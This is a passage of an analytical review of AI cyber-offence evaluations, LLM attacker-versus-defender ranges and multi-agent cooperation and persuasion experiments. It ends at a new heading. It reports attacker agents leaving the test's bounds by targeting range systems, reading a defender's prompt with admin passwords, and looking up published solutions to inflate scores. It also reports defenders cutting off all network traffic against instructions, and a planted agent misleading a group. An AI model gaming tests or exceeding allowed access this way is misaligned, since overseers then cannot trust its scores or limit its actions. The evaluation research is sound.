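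The scaffold, the software around a model, is another possible cause of failure. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the consulting firm tested the models on breaking into a live network, only Claude Mythos finished. Adding a cheap piece of software around the models then closed the gap. A ranking under one simple scaffold may therefore partly reflect how much each model depends on its scaffold. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy in UK AISI's setup don't show whether it would have succeeded with a better one.

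### How the National Cyber Security Centre used the results

The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* accompanied the Zero Energy results on 1 December 2026. According to KBY Technologies' summary, it advises organisations to treat a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and to reassess risks they had accepted as manageable.

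The NCSC cautioned that the range results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But it thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some UK company networks, particularly those that fall short of its two sets of security standards, Cyber Essentials and the Cyber Assessment Framework. Its argument is that many companies are less well protected than Zero Energy. This is plausible for the protections themselves, but a company with weaker protections may still have people who respond to alerts, which Zero Energy did not. The NCSC expects that such attacks would probably be detectable, but detection helps only if someone responds in time.

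The NCSC also expects open-weight models to reach similar cyber capability during 2027, because UK AISI's work suggests that they trail the best models by four to six months. Counted from the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, that lag would end between March and May 2027. The forecast assumes that a general lag between models also applies to long, difficult attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol's complete failure is a reason for some caution, because a model that is only slightly behind on single tasks can be far behind on a range.

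For technical teams, the NCSC set three priorities:

- Remove internet access from systems that don't need it, and apply security updates to the rest within hours.
- Replace or disconnect old internet-facing systems that nobody can update or monitor.
- Strengthen the wider network with better login security, tested backups and practice in responding to incidents.

The NCSC itself says this advice is not new. The range results support acting on it urgently more than they support its order of priorities. UK AISI did not vary how quickly Zero Energy received updates or how many of its systems faced the internet, so the results can't show which measure would have stopped the models or slowed them most. Testing the models on two versions of the range that differed only in their updates would provide some of that evidence.

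Officials also had not seen the effect in attack figures when the NCSC released its annual report in November 2026. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that software makers were finding and fixing far more flaws, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

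## Cyber ranges with an AI defender

Zero Energy had strong protections, but nobody responded when an agent set off an alert. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that ranges made of passive, vulnerable systems may soon be saturated, and that tests should include active defenders even though adding them makes testing much more complex and expensive. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran a language model attacker on the same networks with and without language model defenders. They call a defended network a dynamic range because it changes independently of the attacker's actions.

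Six of the nine authors work for Alias Robotics, which makes both the scaffold, called CAI, and the smaller of the two defender models, alias2-mini. The other three work for CYBER RANGES, which supplied the two most realistic networks. The paper declares no competing interests. The CYBER RANGES networks are confidential, so outsiders can't repeat that part of the work.

### Three tiers of networks

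The researchers first measured how far the attacker got without a defender.

| Tier | Networks | Time limit | Best result without a defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack The Box PRO Labs | Two commercial training labs, with 2 and 15 machines | About 8 hours | 5 of 5 flags and 14 of 27 flags |
| MHBench | Eight open-source networks of up to 30 hosts | 60 minutes | 67 of 164 flags |
| CYBER RANGES | Two professional exercises, with about 20 and 15 hosts | None | 11 hosts and 16 hosts |

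Claude Opus 4.5 solved the smaller PRO Lab, and Claude Opus 4.6 achieved the other results. PRO Labs don't let testers install their own agents, so the researchers could add defenders only to the other two tiers.

*Incalmo* (2025) introduced MHBench, which has 40 networks, 30 of them with layouts generated by an algorithm. A related framework in *Perry* (2025) saves a copy of every host and restores it before each run, so a tester can start defended and undefended runs from the same state. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) cautions that such networks are still too small and static to support general conclusions about large companies.

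The attacker, Opus 4.6, took 67 flags in total. These included every flag on the four small and medium networks, 20 of 30 on one large network and 8 of 25 on another, so it must have taken none of the 70 flags on the remaining two networks in the hour it had. This fits poorly with the conclusion of Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues that ranges without defenders offer "diminishing resistance".

### Where to place the defenders

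The researchers compared three defender placements on two MHBench networks: a single defender on a host at a chokepoint that attacks were likely to pass through, a separate defender on every host, and a single defender with full administrative access to all the hosts. The attacker was always Opus 4.6, and the defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini. Each cell gives the result for the Opus 4.6 defender first, and the costs cover only the defenders.

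| Placement | Flags taken, 6 hosts | Defender cost | Flags taken, 30 hosts | Defender cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defender | 6 of 6 | – | 20 of 30 | – |
| Chokepoint: web server | 4 / 4 | $10.39 / $7.88 | 18 / 18 | $2.10 / $11 |
| Chokepoint: database | – | – | 20 / 20 | $2.30 / $15 |
| Chokepoint: employee's machine | – | – | 21 / 20 | $1.85 / $2.65 |
| One defender per host | 0 / 0 | $11 / $51 | 0 / 0 | $63 / $2.15 |
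| One defender with access to all hosts | 0 / 0 | $2.81 / $6.41 | 0 / 0 | $1.31 / $2.05 |

The paper's introduction describes a drop from 100% to 0% on both networks, but on the larger one the attacker had taken only two thirds of the flags to begin with.

Defending chokepoints failed because the attacker had equally good alternatives. The smaller network had a second web server like the defended one, and the larger network had ten. Malacaria and Zhang's risk formula captures this problem. The database was a real chokepoint on the map, but the attacker never reached that part of the network, with or without a defender.

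The paper's success measure obscures this because it counts every flag the attacker missed as a success for the defence, including the ten that the attacker also missed on the undefended network. The database defender therefore scores 33% even though it changed nothing.

As long as every host was covered, one defender worked as well as many. With Opus 4.6 on the larger network, a single defender cost $1.31 and thirty separate ones cost $63. The costs for alias2-mini are harder to explain, since thirty agents cost much less than six agents did. However, a single defender with access to everything creates a new risk, because an attacker that took over its machine would gain the same access.

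The paper gives one result for each combination of network, placement and model. The attacker captured no flags in the eight runs with full coverage, but if these are treated as repeats of one experiment, the true rate at which it would capture a flag could still be as high as 31% at the 95% confidence level. Timings vary even more than flag counts. On the larger network, the attacker took its first flag after 22 minutes without a defender and after 51 minutes with alias2-mini on the database, although it never reached the defended machine. Most of that delay is probably chance, so a single slow run is weak evidence that a defence works.

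Blocked traffic also helps explain the zeros, which makes them less impressive. The prompt told defenders that keeping services running was critical, but on the larger network the defenders with full coverage set the firewalls to refuse traffic by default. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that this made every server unreachable. They did not measure uptime, so a defender that disconnected the whole network would have earned the same perfect score. Nyberg and colleagues did penalize defenders for disruption in their Swedish range.

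Most of the defence on MHBench was also preparation. The defenders finished securing the hosts within 15 minutes, and in the undefended runs the attacker had not yet taken a flag on either network by that point. The results therefore show that an agent can secure a small network quickly, but give little evidence of how it responds to an intruder already inside.

### The two professional ranges

Range A represents a technology company, and range B represents a healthcare provider and a government agency. The defender received administrative passwords, access to the monitoring systems, a full description of the network and a 30-minute head start. The attacker had to discover the internal network itself.

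| Range | Defender | Session length | Hosts compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None, first session | 5 h 4 min | 6 of 13 |
| A | None, second session | 4 h 11 min | 11 of 13 |
| A | Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | 6 of 13 |
| A | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 of 13 |
| B | None, four sessions | 4 h 10 min to 22 h 18 min | 3, 8, 3 and 16 |
| B | Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 of 15 |
| B | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 of 15 |

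(The 16 hosts on range B include machines that the attacker found beyond the 15 in the original plan.)

The reported 45% reduction on range A compares the 6 hosts lost with Opus 4.6 defending to the 11 lost in the undefended session with more losses. The other undefended session also ended with 6 hosts lost, because some workstations crashed. With only one defended run, the reduction could easily be chance.

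The session with Opus 4.6 defending lasted about three times as long as the better undefended one, which the researchers describe as a tripling of the time to compromise. But the attacker took control of the company's central account system after about four and a half hours. In sessions longer than eight hours, the scaffold had to summarise the attacker's earlier work, and the summaries lost details, so the attacker repeated steps it had already completed. Some of the extra time may therefore have come from this repetition rather than from the defence. The defender forced the attacker to find new passwords, but it left the default passwords on the monitoring systems, which the attacker then used against it.

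On range B, the drop from 16 hosts to none was measured over unequal amounts of time. The attacker spent about 48 hours in the four undefended sessions, some of which the researchers also used to test different attacker setups. Both defended sessions ended in under seven hours, when the researchers judged that the attacker had stopped making progress. In the shortest undefended session, which lasted just over four hours, the attacker reached only 3 hosts, so over a similar period the reduction was from about 3 to 0.

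The logs still provide good evidence that the Opus 4.6 defender helped on range B. It detected the attacker after 32 minutes and shut it out 16 minutes later, and the attacker spent the next six hours failing to get back in. The alias2-mini defender put its firewall rules on its own machine and monitored the wrong part of the network. It never detected the attack, but the attacker compromised nothing, which the researchers attribute to the range's existing protections, such as strong passwords. An attacker can evidently score zero on range B in one session without effective opposition, so the zero against Opus 4.6 can't be credited entirely to the defender.

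The paper summarises its results as a reduction in attacker success to between 0% and 55%. The upper figure comes from range A, where the attacker compromised 6 of 11 hosts. That summary leaves out the chokepoint defenders, which let the attacker take at least 60% of the flags, and alias2-mini on range A, which did not reduce the number of compromised hosts.

### Why a weak attacker could be a good defender

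As an attacker, alias2-mini captured none of the 164 flags in MHBench and only 1 of 27 in the larger PRO Lab. But it defended MHBench almost exactly as well as Opus 4.6 and often finished securing the hosts sooner.

The attacker and defender had very different tasks. The attacker had to explore an unfamiliar network and complete a chain of steps, and failing at any step could stop it. The defender had administrative access and a prompt that listed standard tasks, such as setting up firewalls and fixing file permissions. It could succeed by blocking one necessary step, and it could block every step by refusing nearly all traffic. The scoring also hides differences between defenders, because no model can do better than reducing the attacker's score to zero.

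alias2-mini failed on Range A, which required more judgement. It split its work among 66 parallel agents but changed no domain passwords and left the default passwords on the monitoring systems. After four hours, it locked itself out of its own machine. By then the attacker had controlled the central account system for more than two hours, so the lockout can't be the main cause of the failure.

On range A, alias2-mini detected the attacker in about 20 minutes and Opus 4.6 in about 2 hours, a factor of six, although the researchers emphasise a factor of ten. They attribute alias2-mini's remaining weakness to a prompt written for Opus 4.6 and expect a tailored prompt to close the gap. This is plausible, since smaller models often need more explicit instructions, but they did not test it. Rerunning alias2-mini on range A with a prompt telling it to replace every default password would show whether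 it lacked the instruction or the ability.

### Attack-and-defence competitions

*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, used a competition in which teams lose points when their services go down. Two teams receive identical vulnerable machines, and each defends its own while attacking the other's. Both teams used Claude Sonnet 4 with the CAI scaffold, with one agent for attack and one for defence. They played 23 matches of 15 minutes each, which gave 46 results for attack and 46 for defence. The models cost $194 in total.

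| What counts as success | Successes out of 46 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker gets into the other team's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender fixes at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender also keeps all services available | 11 | 23.9% |
| In addition, the other team never gets in | 7 | 15.2% |

Defenders appeared significantly better than attackers when they only had to fix one flaw. When they also had to maintain uptime, fewer than half of those who had fixed a flaw still succeeded. The others often failed because they had changed unrelated settings. The defenders' success rate was not significantly different from the attackers' 28.3% under either of the two stricter definitions of defence.

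The two roles may still differ in difficulty. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between attack and the uptime version of defence runs from 13.6 percentage points in favour of defence to 22.3 in favour of attack. With 46 results per role, a study would reliably detect only a very large gap, roughly 28% against 57%.

The comparison also depends on whether a failed attack counts as a successful defence. Attackers got into 13 of the 46 machines, so 33, or 72%, stayed free of intruders. By that measure, defence did far better than attack. But many of those 33 machines were safe only because the attacker failed on its own, and the strictest definition counts a machine as a defensive failure if nobody fixed a flaw, even when nobody got in. Reasonable definitions can therefore give defence rates from 15% to 72%.

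Other conditions favoured the defenders, who started with full control of their machines while attackers knew only an address. Fifteen minutes was also often too short to complete an attack. Twelve of the 23 matches ended in draws, and captured flags decided only 3 of the others. People had to redirect some agents during the matches, so the results don't measure fully independent play. The competition platform closed in June 2025, which limited the number of matches and prevents anyone from repeating the study under the same conditions.

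### Do opponents who improve together prevent saturation?

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that dynamic ranges will stay difficult because attackers and defenders use the same models. They expect defence to improve as much as attack on a defended network, whereas a better model eventually solves everything on a fixed one.

The Bradley-Terry model shows what this assumes. In it, the attacker's chance of success depends only on the gap between its strength $a$ and the defender's strength $d$. If each generation of models adds $g_a$ to attack and $g_d$ to defence, then after $n$ generations

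$$a-d = (a_0-d_0) + n(g_a-g_d).$$

The success rate stays constant only if $g_a = g_d$. As an invented example, suppose the attacker starts with a 50% success rate and each generation adds 1.0 to attack and 0.8 to defence. The attacker then succeeds 73% of the time after five generations and 88% after ten. The test approaches saturation even though defence improves in every generation.

In the full-coverage setting on MHBench, the attacker already scored zero against both defenders, so the test could not show which defender was better. If the attacker and defenders improved equally, the contest would stay one-sided and the test still could not tell the defenders apart.

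The results for alias2-mini also count against the idea that attack and defence abilities improve together. It was far worse than Opus 4.6 at attack but equally successful at defence on MHBench. The two roles seem to require different amounts of capability, at least on those networks. A direct test would pair attackers and defenders from several generations of models, but Opus 4.6 was the attacker in every defended run, so the experiments don't show what happens when both sides improve.

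The researchers describe attackers and defenders as moving towards an "adversarial equilibrium", but they do not measure one. A defender at a chokepoint could do better by covering every host, so those runs were not at a Nash equilibrium. We don't know whether the attacker could also do better, because the researchers compared several defences against essentially one attacker. That attacker was noisy despite instructions to be stealthy, and the researchers acknowledge that this probably makes the defenders look better at detection than they are. The experiments also did not show any movement towards an equilibrium, because neither agent learned from one session to the next.

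*Certifying Ghosts* (2026) also calls the lack of a significant difference in the competition results "an equilibrium, not an attacker runaway". But a wide confidence interval that includes zero is compatible with either side having a substantial advantage.

Researchers could test the claim with the empirical method that Wellman and colleagues describe. Playing each of four attackers against each of four defenders ten times on MHBench would take 160 one-hour runs, and a defender with access to all hosts costs only a few dollars per run.

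*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses a theoretical model, rather than matches between agents, to study an arms race in which attackers and defenders both keep investing. It finds that an initial advantage for attackers can compound. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) reviews incident reports and capability studies and finds no measured advantage for either side, partly because nobody has a common measure of how fast attackers and defenders work.

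Even if attackers and defenders were perfectly balanced, win rates would not show whether attackers had improved. If an attacker won half its matches in 2026 and its successor won half in 2027 against a better defender, the scores would be the same although attack capability had grown. Testers could also run every new attacker against an old defender kept as a fixed reference. Those matches would show absolute progress until attackers beat the old defender nearly every time, while matches against the current defender would keep the test difficult.

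### Attackers that went outside the test

Adding a defender also gives an attacker more reason to look for a way around the test. When defenders blocked the attacker from its targets, it sometimes turned to the systems that ran the range or to the defender's machine. In one session, both agents shared a management machine, and the attacker found the defender's prompt there, which included administrative passwords. In response, the researchers declared some systems out of bounds and gave the agents separate machines.

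In the larger PRO Lab, a team of Opus 4.6 agents attacking without a defender present also went outside the test, by looking up published solutions. The team appeared to capture 19 flags, but the researchers could verify only 14. Rules in a prompt may be enough to stop this in one experiment, but blocking outside network access gives a tester much better grounds for trusting the score.

### Later tests with live opponents

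*Synthetic APTs* (2026) varies the attacker's behaviour while keeping its model fixed. Opus 4.6 plays five profiles of advanced attackers on two ranges. The defenders run on different models and again start 30 minutes before the attacker. The study measures how many hosts each attacker compromises and how long the defender takes to detect it. This design can show whether a defence works only against one style of attack. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* cannot show this because it uses a single attacker.

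*A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration, Automation* (2026) reverses the roles in CAGE 4, the simulated network described earlier. A language model plans the attack, and a reinforcement learning program carries it out against the five defenders of the H-MARL Expert team. CAGE 4 penalises disruption to users, which the MHBench tests do not, but neither side uses real tools.

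Larger samples are also becoming available. In November 2026, *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始*, from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, covered 466 matches between security agents, about 20 times as many as Balassone and colleagues could run. A sample of that size can reveal much smaller differences between attack and defence, provided that the scoring counts the harm each defence does to the network's users.

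## Groups of agents: size, rules and lines of communication

The contests described so far had two sides. In a larger group, a tester can also vary the rules that determine what an agent gains by helping the others, and can choose which agents are able to exchange messages.

### Public goods and shared resources

In a public goods game, each player receives some tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by a fixed factor and divides it equally among all players, including those who put in nothing. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, give player $i$ a payoff of

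$$e - c_i + \frac{\alpha}{N}\,\big(c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_N\big),$$

where $e$ is the number of tokens each player starts with, $c_i$ the player's contribution, $N$ the number of players and $\alpha$ the multiplier, which lies between 1 and $N$.

Suppose four players have 10 tokens each, the game doubles the pool, and each player contributes either everything or nothing.

| Other players who contribute | Payoff for contributing | Payoff for keeping the tokens |
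|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 |
| 2 | 15 | 20 |
| 3 | 20 | 25 |

Each contributed token is doubled and split equally among the four players, so the contributor gets back only half a token. A player who keeps all 10 tokens therefore earns 5 more than by contributing them, whatever the others do. Yet if all four contribute everything, each ends with 20 tokens, compared with 10 if nobody contributes. This is the same conflict as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it is harder to resolve because a player who stops contributing to punish a free rider also hurts everyone else.

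Shared-resource games have the same conflict, but the players take from a stock that regrows. GovSim (Piatti et al., 2024) tested whether language model agents could manage such a stock. Smaller models consistently used it up. Other researchers have since repeated the test in several languages and adapted it to other games.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple version. Four players share a stock that starts at 16. If each takes 2, the remaining 8 regrow to 16. If each takes 4, nothing is left and the stock never recovers. Over 20 rounds, players can earn 42 each by taking 2 in every round but the last, when they take 4. If they all take 4 in the first round, they earn only 4 each in total. If just one player takes 4 in the first round, that player gains an extra 2 and the stock regrows to only 13.5.

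### Optional punishment and the question of reasoning

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave groups of seven agents 20 tokens a round for 15 rounds and multiplied contributions by 1.6. At the start of each round, every agent joined one of two subgroups, each with its own pool. In one subgroup, members could respond to each other's contributions by spending 1 token to either give another member 1 token or take 3 away. The other subgroup did not allow this. Agents could not send messages, and the prompt did not set a goal.

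| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Rounds in the subgroup with sanctions | Tokens earned per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning* | 12.6 | 70.5% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 42.9% | 43.7 |
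| o1-preview* | 9.2 | 47.6% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 39.8 |

*One run; the other rows average five.

The reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini, contributed less than all the others. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had not expected this, and they conclude that better reasoning can make models worse at cooperating. But every reasoning model in the test came from OpenAI, so something else in their training could be responsible. Contributions rose with more reasoning across the three o3-mini rows, which are a better comparison because they differ only in the amount of reasoning. This suggests the opposite effect, but the evidence is also weak because the highest setting had a single run with large swings.

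The experiment also does not show that punishment raises contributions, because the agents chose whether to join the subgroup with sanctions. A model inclined to cooperate may simply prefer that subgroup. Models that joined it more often did not always contribute more. For example, o3-mini at medium reasoning always joined it and contributed about half its tokens, while GPT-4o-mini joined it much less often and contributed three quarters.

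Punishment seems to have reduced earnings. Without sanctions, everyone would earn 40 tokens a round if nobody contributed and 52 if everybody contributed everything, so a group that contributes $c$ on average should earn $40 + 0.6c$. GPT-4o, which never punished, earned almost exactly the 48.2 tokens this formula predicts, but GPT-4o-mini earned 7.5 fewer than the predicted 48.9. Punishment probably explains the shortfall, because each token spent on it destroys four in all, whereas rewards only move tokens from one agent to another. In its single run, o3-mini at high reasoning earned less than the 40 tokens it would have had if nobody had done anything.

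To isolate the effect of punishment, a tester would compare a game with and without it, and would not let agents opt out in either version. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) includes two games that come close to this. In the first, ten players each take up to 10 units from a stock of 100. In the second, they can then pay to sanction members of their own group who took too much.

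### Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of rule on the same games and models. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. Each model was prompted to maximise its own points. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a pricing game that rewards undercutting, and a game in which one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns.

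In a single round without extra rules, the newer models nearly always defected, in most cases 100% of the time. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time, but in the public goods game it contributed only about 20% of the time.

The public goods game shows how each rule could change this. Each of three players has 1 unit, and the multiplier is 1.5. If all three contribute, each earns 1.5. If only one holds back, that player earns 2, and if nobody contributes, each earns 1.

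- **Repetition.** The same players continue after each round with probability $\delta$. If the others stop contributing for good after one free ride, contributing throughout pays at least as well when $1.5/(1-\delta) \ge 2 + \delta/(1-\delta)$, which simplifies to $\delta \ge 0.5$. The experiment used 0.8.
- **Reputation.** Players meet new partners each round and see those partners' last three rounds. A fuller version adds the records of the partners' earlier partners.
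- **Mediation.** A player can hand its decision to a mediator that has published its plan, for example to contribute if all three players hand over and to keep the tokens otherwise. If the other two hand over, joining them earns 1.5 and staying out earns 1.
- **Contracts.** Players agree on payments that depend on their actions. If every free rider must pay 0.6, split between the other two, contributing earns 0.1 more than free-riding in every case.

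The agents themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them. The table gives average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more gradually replaced those that earned less.

| Rule | All six models equally common | After higher earners spread |
|---|---|---|
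| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller records | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game, a group's average on this scale equals its share of cooperative choices. In the other two games, the average and the share can differ, so the pooled figures only approximate cooperation rates. Averages also don't show how evenly points were split. Under contracts, for example, Gemini without reasoning earned 1.14 and Claude 0.56 because the agreed payments moved points between them.

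Tewolde and colleagues proved that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under each kind of rule if repeated play is likely enough to continue. The proof doesn't show how well each rule would work, because always defecting is also an equilibrium under all of them. The large differences between the rules surprised the researchers, so their ranking comes from the results rather than from a prediction.

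Some results went against the theory. The proof for reputation needs the fuller records, yet the models did worse with them. A lower chance of further rounds should weaken the reason to protect a reputation, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma the models cooperated more when that chance was lower. They also cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record, which removes the reason to build a good reputation.

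Reasoning made little difference here. Under repetition, Gemini 3 Flash earned 0.63 with reasoning and 0.65 without it. Under mediation, it earned 0.87 with reasoning and 0.85 without it. The contrast with the 2025 experiment may come from the prompts. CoopEval tells models to maximise their own points, which should lead them to defect in a single round, so it mostly measures whether they notice when a rule has made cooperation profitable. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues set no goal, so they came closer to measuring a tendency to cooperate. Together, the two studies give no good reason to expect reasoning to make a model cooperate more or less.

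### Groups of 4 and groups of 64

Willis and colleagues varied the number of players. Asking a model for every move in a group of hundreds would be expensive, so they had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini describe strategies in words and then turn them into code. Half of the prompts asked for a strategy that served the group and half for a selfish one. The resulting 9,216 programs played 20-round games in which their only information was how many players had cooperated in the previous round.

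The three games were the public goods game, the shared stock, and a game in which everyone benefits if at least half the group pays to prevent a disaster. In a simulation, 512 users each started with a model and an attitude and tended to copy users who had earned more. The table shows the results after 2,000 generations. Welfare runs from 0% for the worst possible total payoff to 100% for the best.

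| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Group-minded users, groups of 4 | Group-minded users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Preventing a disaster | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared stock | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

With a multiplier of 2, welfare in the public goods game equals the share of players who contribute, so the welfare results imply that this share fell from 65% to 4%.

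The return on each contribution also shrank as the group grew. The multiplier stayed at 2, so a player who contributed 1 token got back 0.5 in a group of 4 and 0.03 in a group of 64. This made free-riding more profitable in larger groups, which could explain part of the fall in cooperation. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* describes a design that keeps the group at three players and varies the multiplier, using 1.1, 2.0 and 2.9. Keeping the return at 0.5 in a group of 64 would take a multiplier of 32, which would make cooperation far more valuable to the group. A tester would need to try several multipliers at each size to separate the effect of group size from that of the return.

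Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups also benefit from luck in how they form. If half of all users are group-minded, one in 16 random groups of four will consist entirely of group-minded users. Such groups earn a lot, and other users copy them. A random group of 64 will almost never consist entirely of group-minded users. The researchers offered this explanation after seeing the results. They also collected one set of programs per game and used it at every group size, so the experiment does not show how a model would act if it learned that it was one of 64 players.

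Some of the difference between group sizes appears even without copying. In the shared-stock game with 64 players, groups consisting only of Gemini's group-minded programs reached just half of the possible welfare, while groups of Claude's or GPT's group-minded programs did well at every size. Gemini did best in the public goods game, where its selfish programs kept welfare fairly high and GPT's selfish programs came close to the worst possible outcome.

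The agents in these large groups could not talk to each other, and neither could those in the study by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), by contrast, studies communication in a four-player game in which agents either harvest apples for themselves or clean to maintain the shared resource. It uses ten group compositions, including six in which one agent of a different type joins three of the same type. Comparing such a group with one of four identical agents shows how a single agent of a different type changes the group.

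### Where a misleading agent sits

Changing which agents can communicate with each other does not change the payoffs. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) studied groups that answer multiple-choice questions by discussion, with one member instructed to defend a wrong answer. In a complete network, every agent hears every other agent. In a star network, a central agent called the hub exchanges messages with all the others, called leaves, which hear only the hub.

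To predict the outcome, they used the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which social scientists developed to describe how people change their opinions:

$$b_i(t+1) = \gamma_i s_i + (1-\gamma_i)\alpha_i\, b_i(t) + (1-\gamma_i)(1-\alpha_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\, b_j(t).$$

Here $b_i(t)$ is agent $i$'s belief after round $t$, expressed as a probability for each answer, and $s_i$ is its starting belief. The weight $w_{ij}$ measures how much attention agent $i$ gives to neighbour $j$. A high $\gamma_i$ keeps the agent close to its starting belief, and a high $\alpha_i$ makes it slow to change its current one.

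Once opinions settle, each honest agent's belief is a mixture of its starting belief, with weight $1-\psi$, and its neighbours' average belief, with weight $\psi$, where

$$\psi = \frac{(1-\gamma)(1-\alpha)}{1-\alpha+\gamma\alpha}.$$

For example, $\gamma = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.75$ give $\psi = 0.5$.

Take one misleading agent that always puts probability 1 on the wrong answer, and five honest agents that start at 0 and pay equal attention to all their neighbours. If the misleading agent is the hub, each leaf hears nobody else and ends at $\psi$. In a complete network, an honest agent's belief $b$ has to satisfy

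$$b = \psi\left(\tfrac{1}{5} + \tfrac{4}{5}b\right), \quad\text{so}\quad b = \frac{\psi}{5-4\psi}.$$

If the misleading agent is a leaf, it can influence the other leaves only through the hub. The hub's belief ends at $\psi/(5-4\psi^2)$, and the honest leaves' beliefs end at $\psi$ times that. The table compares the predicted average belief of the five honest agents with the experiment's results.

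| Position of the misleading agent | Belief in the wrong answer, $\psi = 0.5$ | Belief in the wrong answer, $\psi = 0.9$ | Measured attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 0.50 | 0.90 | 65% |
| Complete network | 0.17 | 0.64 | 33% |
| Leaf of a star | 0.08 | 0.47 | 24% |

Attack success is the share of honest agents that began with the right answer and ended with a wrong one, so only the order of the rows can be compared with the calculated beliefs. Abedini and colleagues proved that this order holds in any group of three or more when $\psi$ lies strictly between 0 and 1. The proof uses no attack data, so the order is a prediction. Position matters less as $\psi$ rises, and agents with no attachment to their starting beliefs would all end up with the wrong answer wherever the misleading agent was placed.

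The experiment used six agents, six language models, ten rounds of discussion, and 200 questions about common sense or the choice of a software tool. It counted only questions that the honest agents all ended up answering correctly when nobody misled them. Comparing a misleading agent at the hub with one at a leaf best isolates the effect of position, because both cases use the same star network and only that agent's place in it changes. Going from a star to a complete network also raises the number of links from 5 to 15, so the agents have more to read.

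The model also followed the agents' opinions closely. When fitted to all the rounds, it explained 85% to 98% of the variation, depending on the language model and the questions. When fitted only to rounds 0 to 7, it explained 77% to 97% of the variation in rounds 8 to 10. The order of the three positions is a more convincing result, because opinions usually settle in fewer than ten rounds and a forecast of no further change might have predicted the later rounds nearly as well.

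### Agreeable agents

Abedini and colleagues also prompted the honest agents to be highly or moderately agreeable, meaning willing to change their answers. They label this trait "stubbornness" in their results table, but the prompts and results fit agreeableness. Each cell gives attack success for highly agreeable agents, then for moderately agreeable agents.

| Model | Hub | Complete network | Leaf |
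|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% / 71% | 93% / 40% | 69% / 17% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95% / 21% | 5% / 14% | 6% / 9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 83% / 47% | 3% / 16% | 2% / 8% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 83% / 82% | 66% / 68% | 63% / 54% |
| Qwen3 235B | 78% / 59% | 29% / 12% | 25% / 10% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 42% / 25% | 36% / 11% | 19% / 7% |

The equations predict that agreeable agents are easier to mislead in every position, and on average they were. But for GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5 mini, the effect reversed outside the hub. An agreeable agent in a complete network receives one wrong answer and four right ones, and these two models may have followed the majority. In the equations, honest neighbours can only weaken the influence of an agent that never changes its answer, so no value of $\psi$ produces the reversal.

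An instruction to resist other agents' arguments would therefore have helped these two models a great deal when the misleading agent was the hub, but made them slightly worse otherwise. Ministral, the smallest model, hardly responded to the instruction when the misleading agent was the hub.

Prompting the honest agents to be more persuasive had a smaller effect, lowering average attack success from about 44% to 37%. Increasing the total number of agents from four to eight also generally lowered attack success, though less when the misleading agent was the hub. The equations predict this as well. In a very large group whose members pay equal attention to everyone they hear, the influence of a misleading hub stays at $\psi$, while that of a misleading leaf or member of a complete network shrinks towards zero.

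### Trust scores

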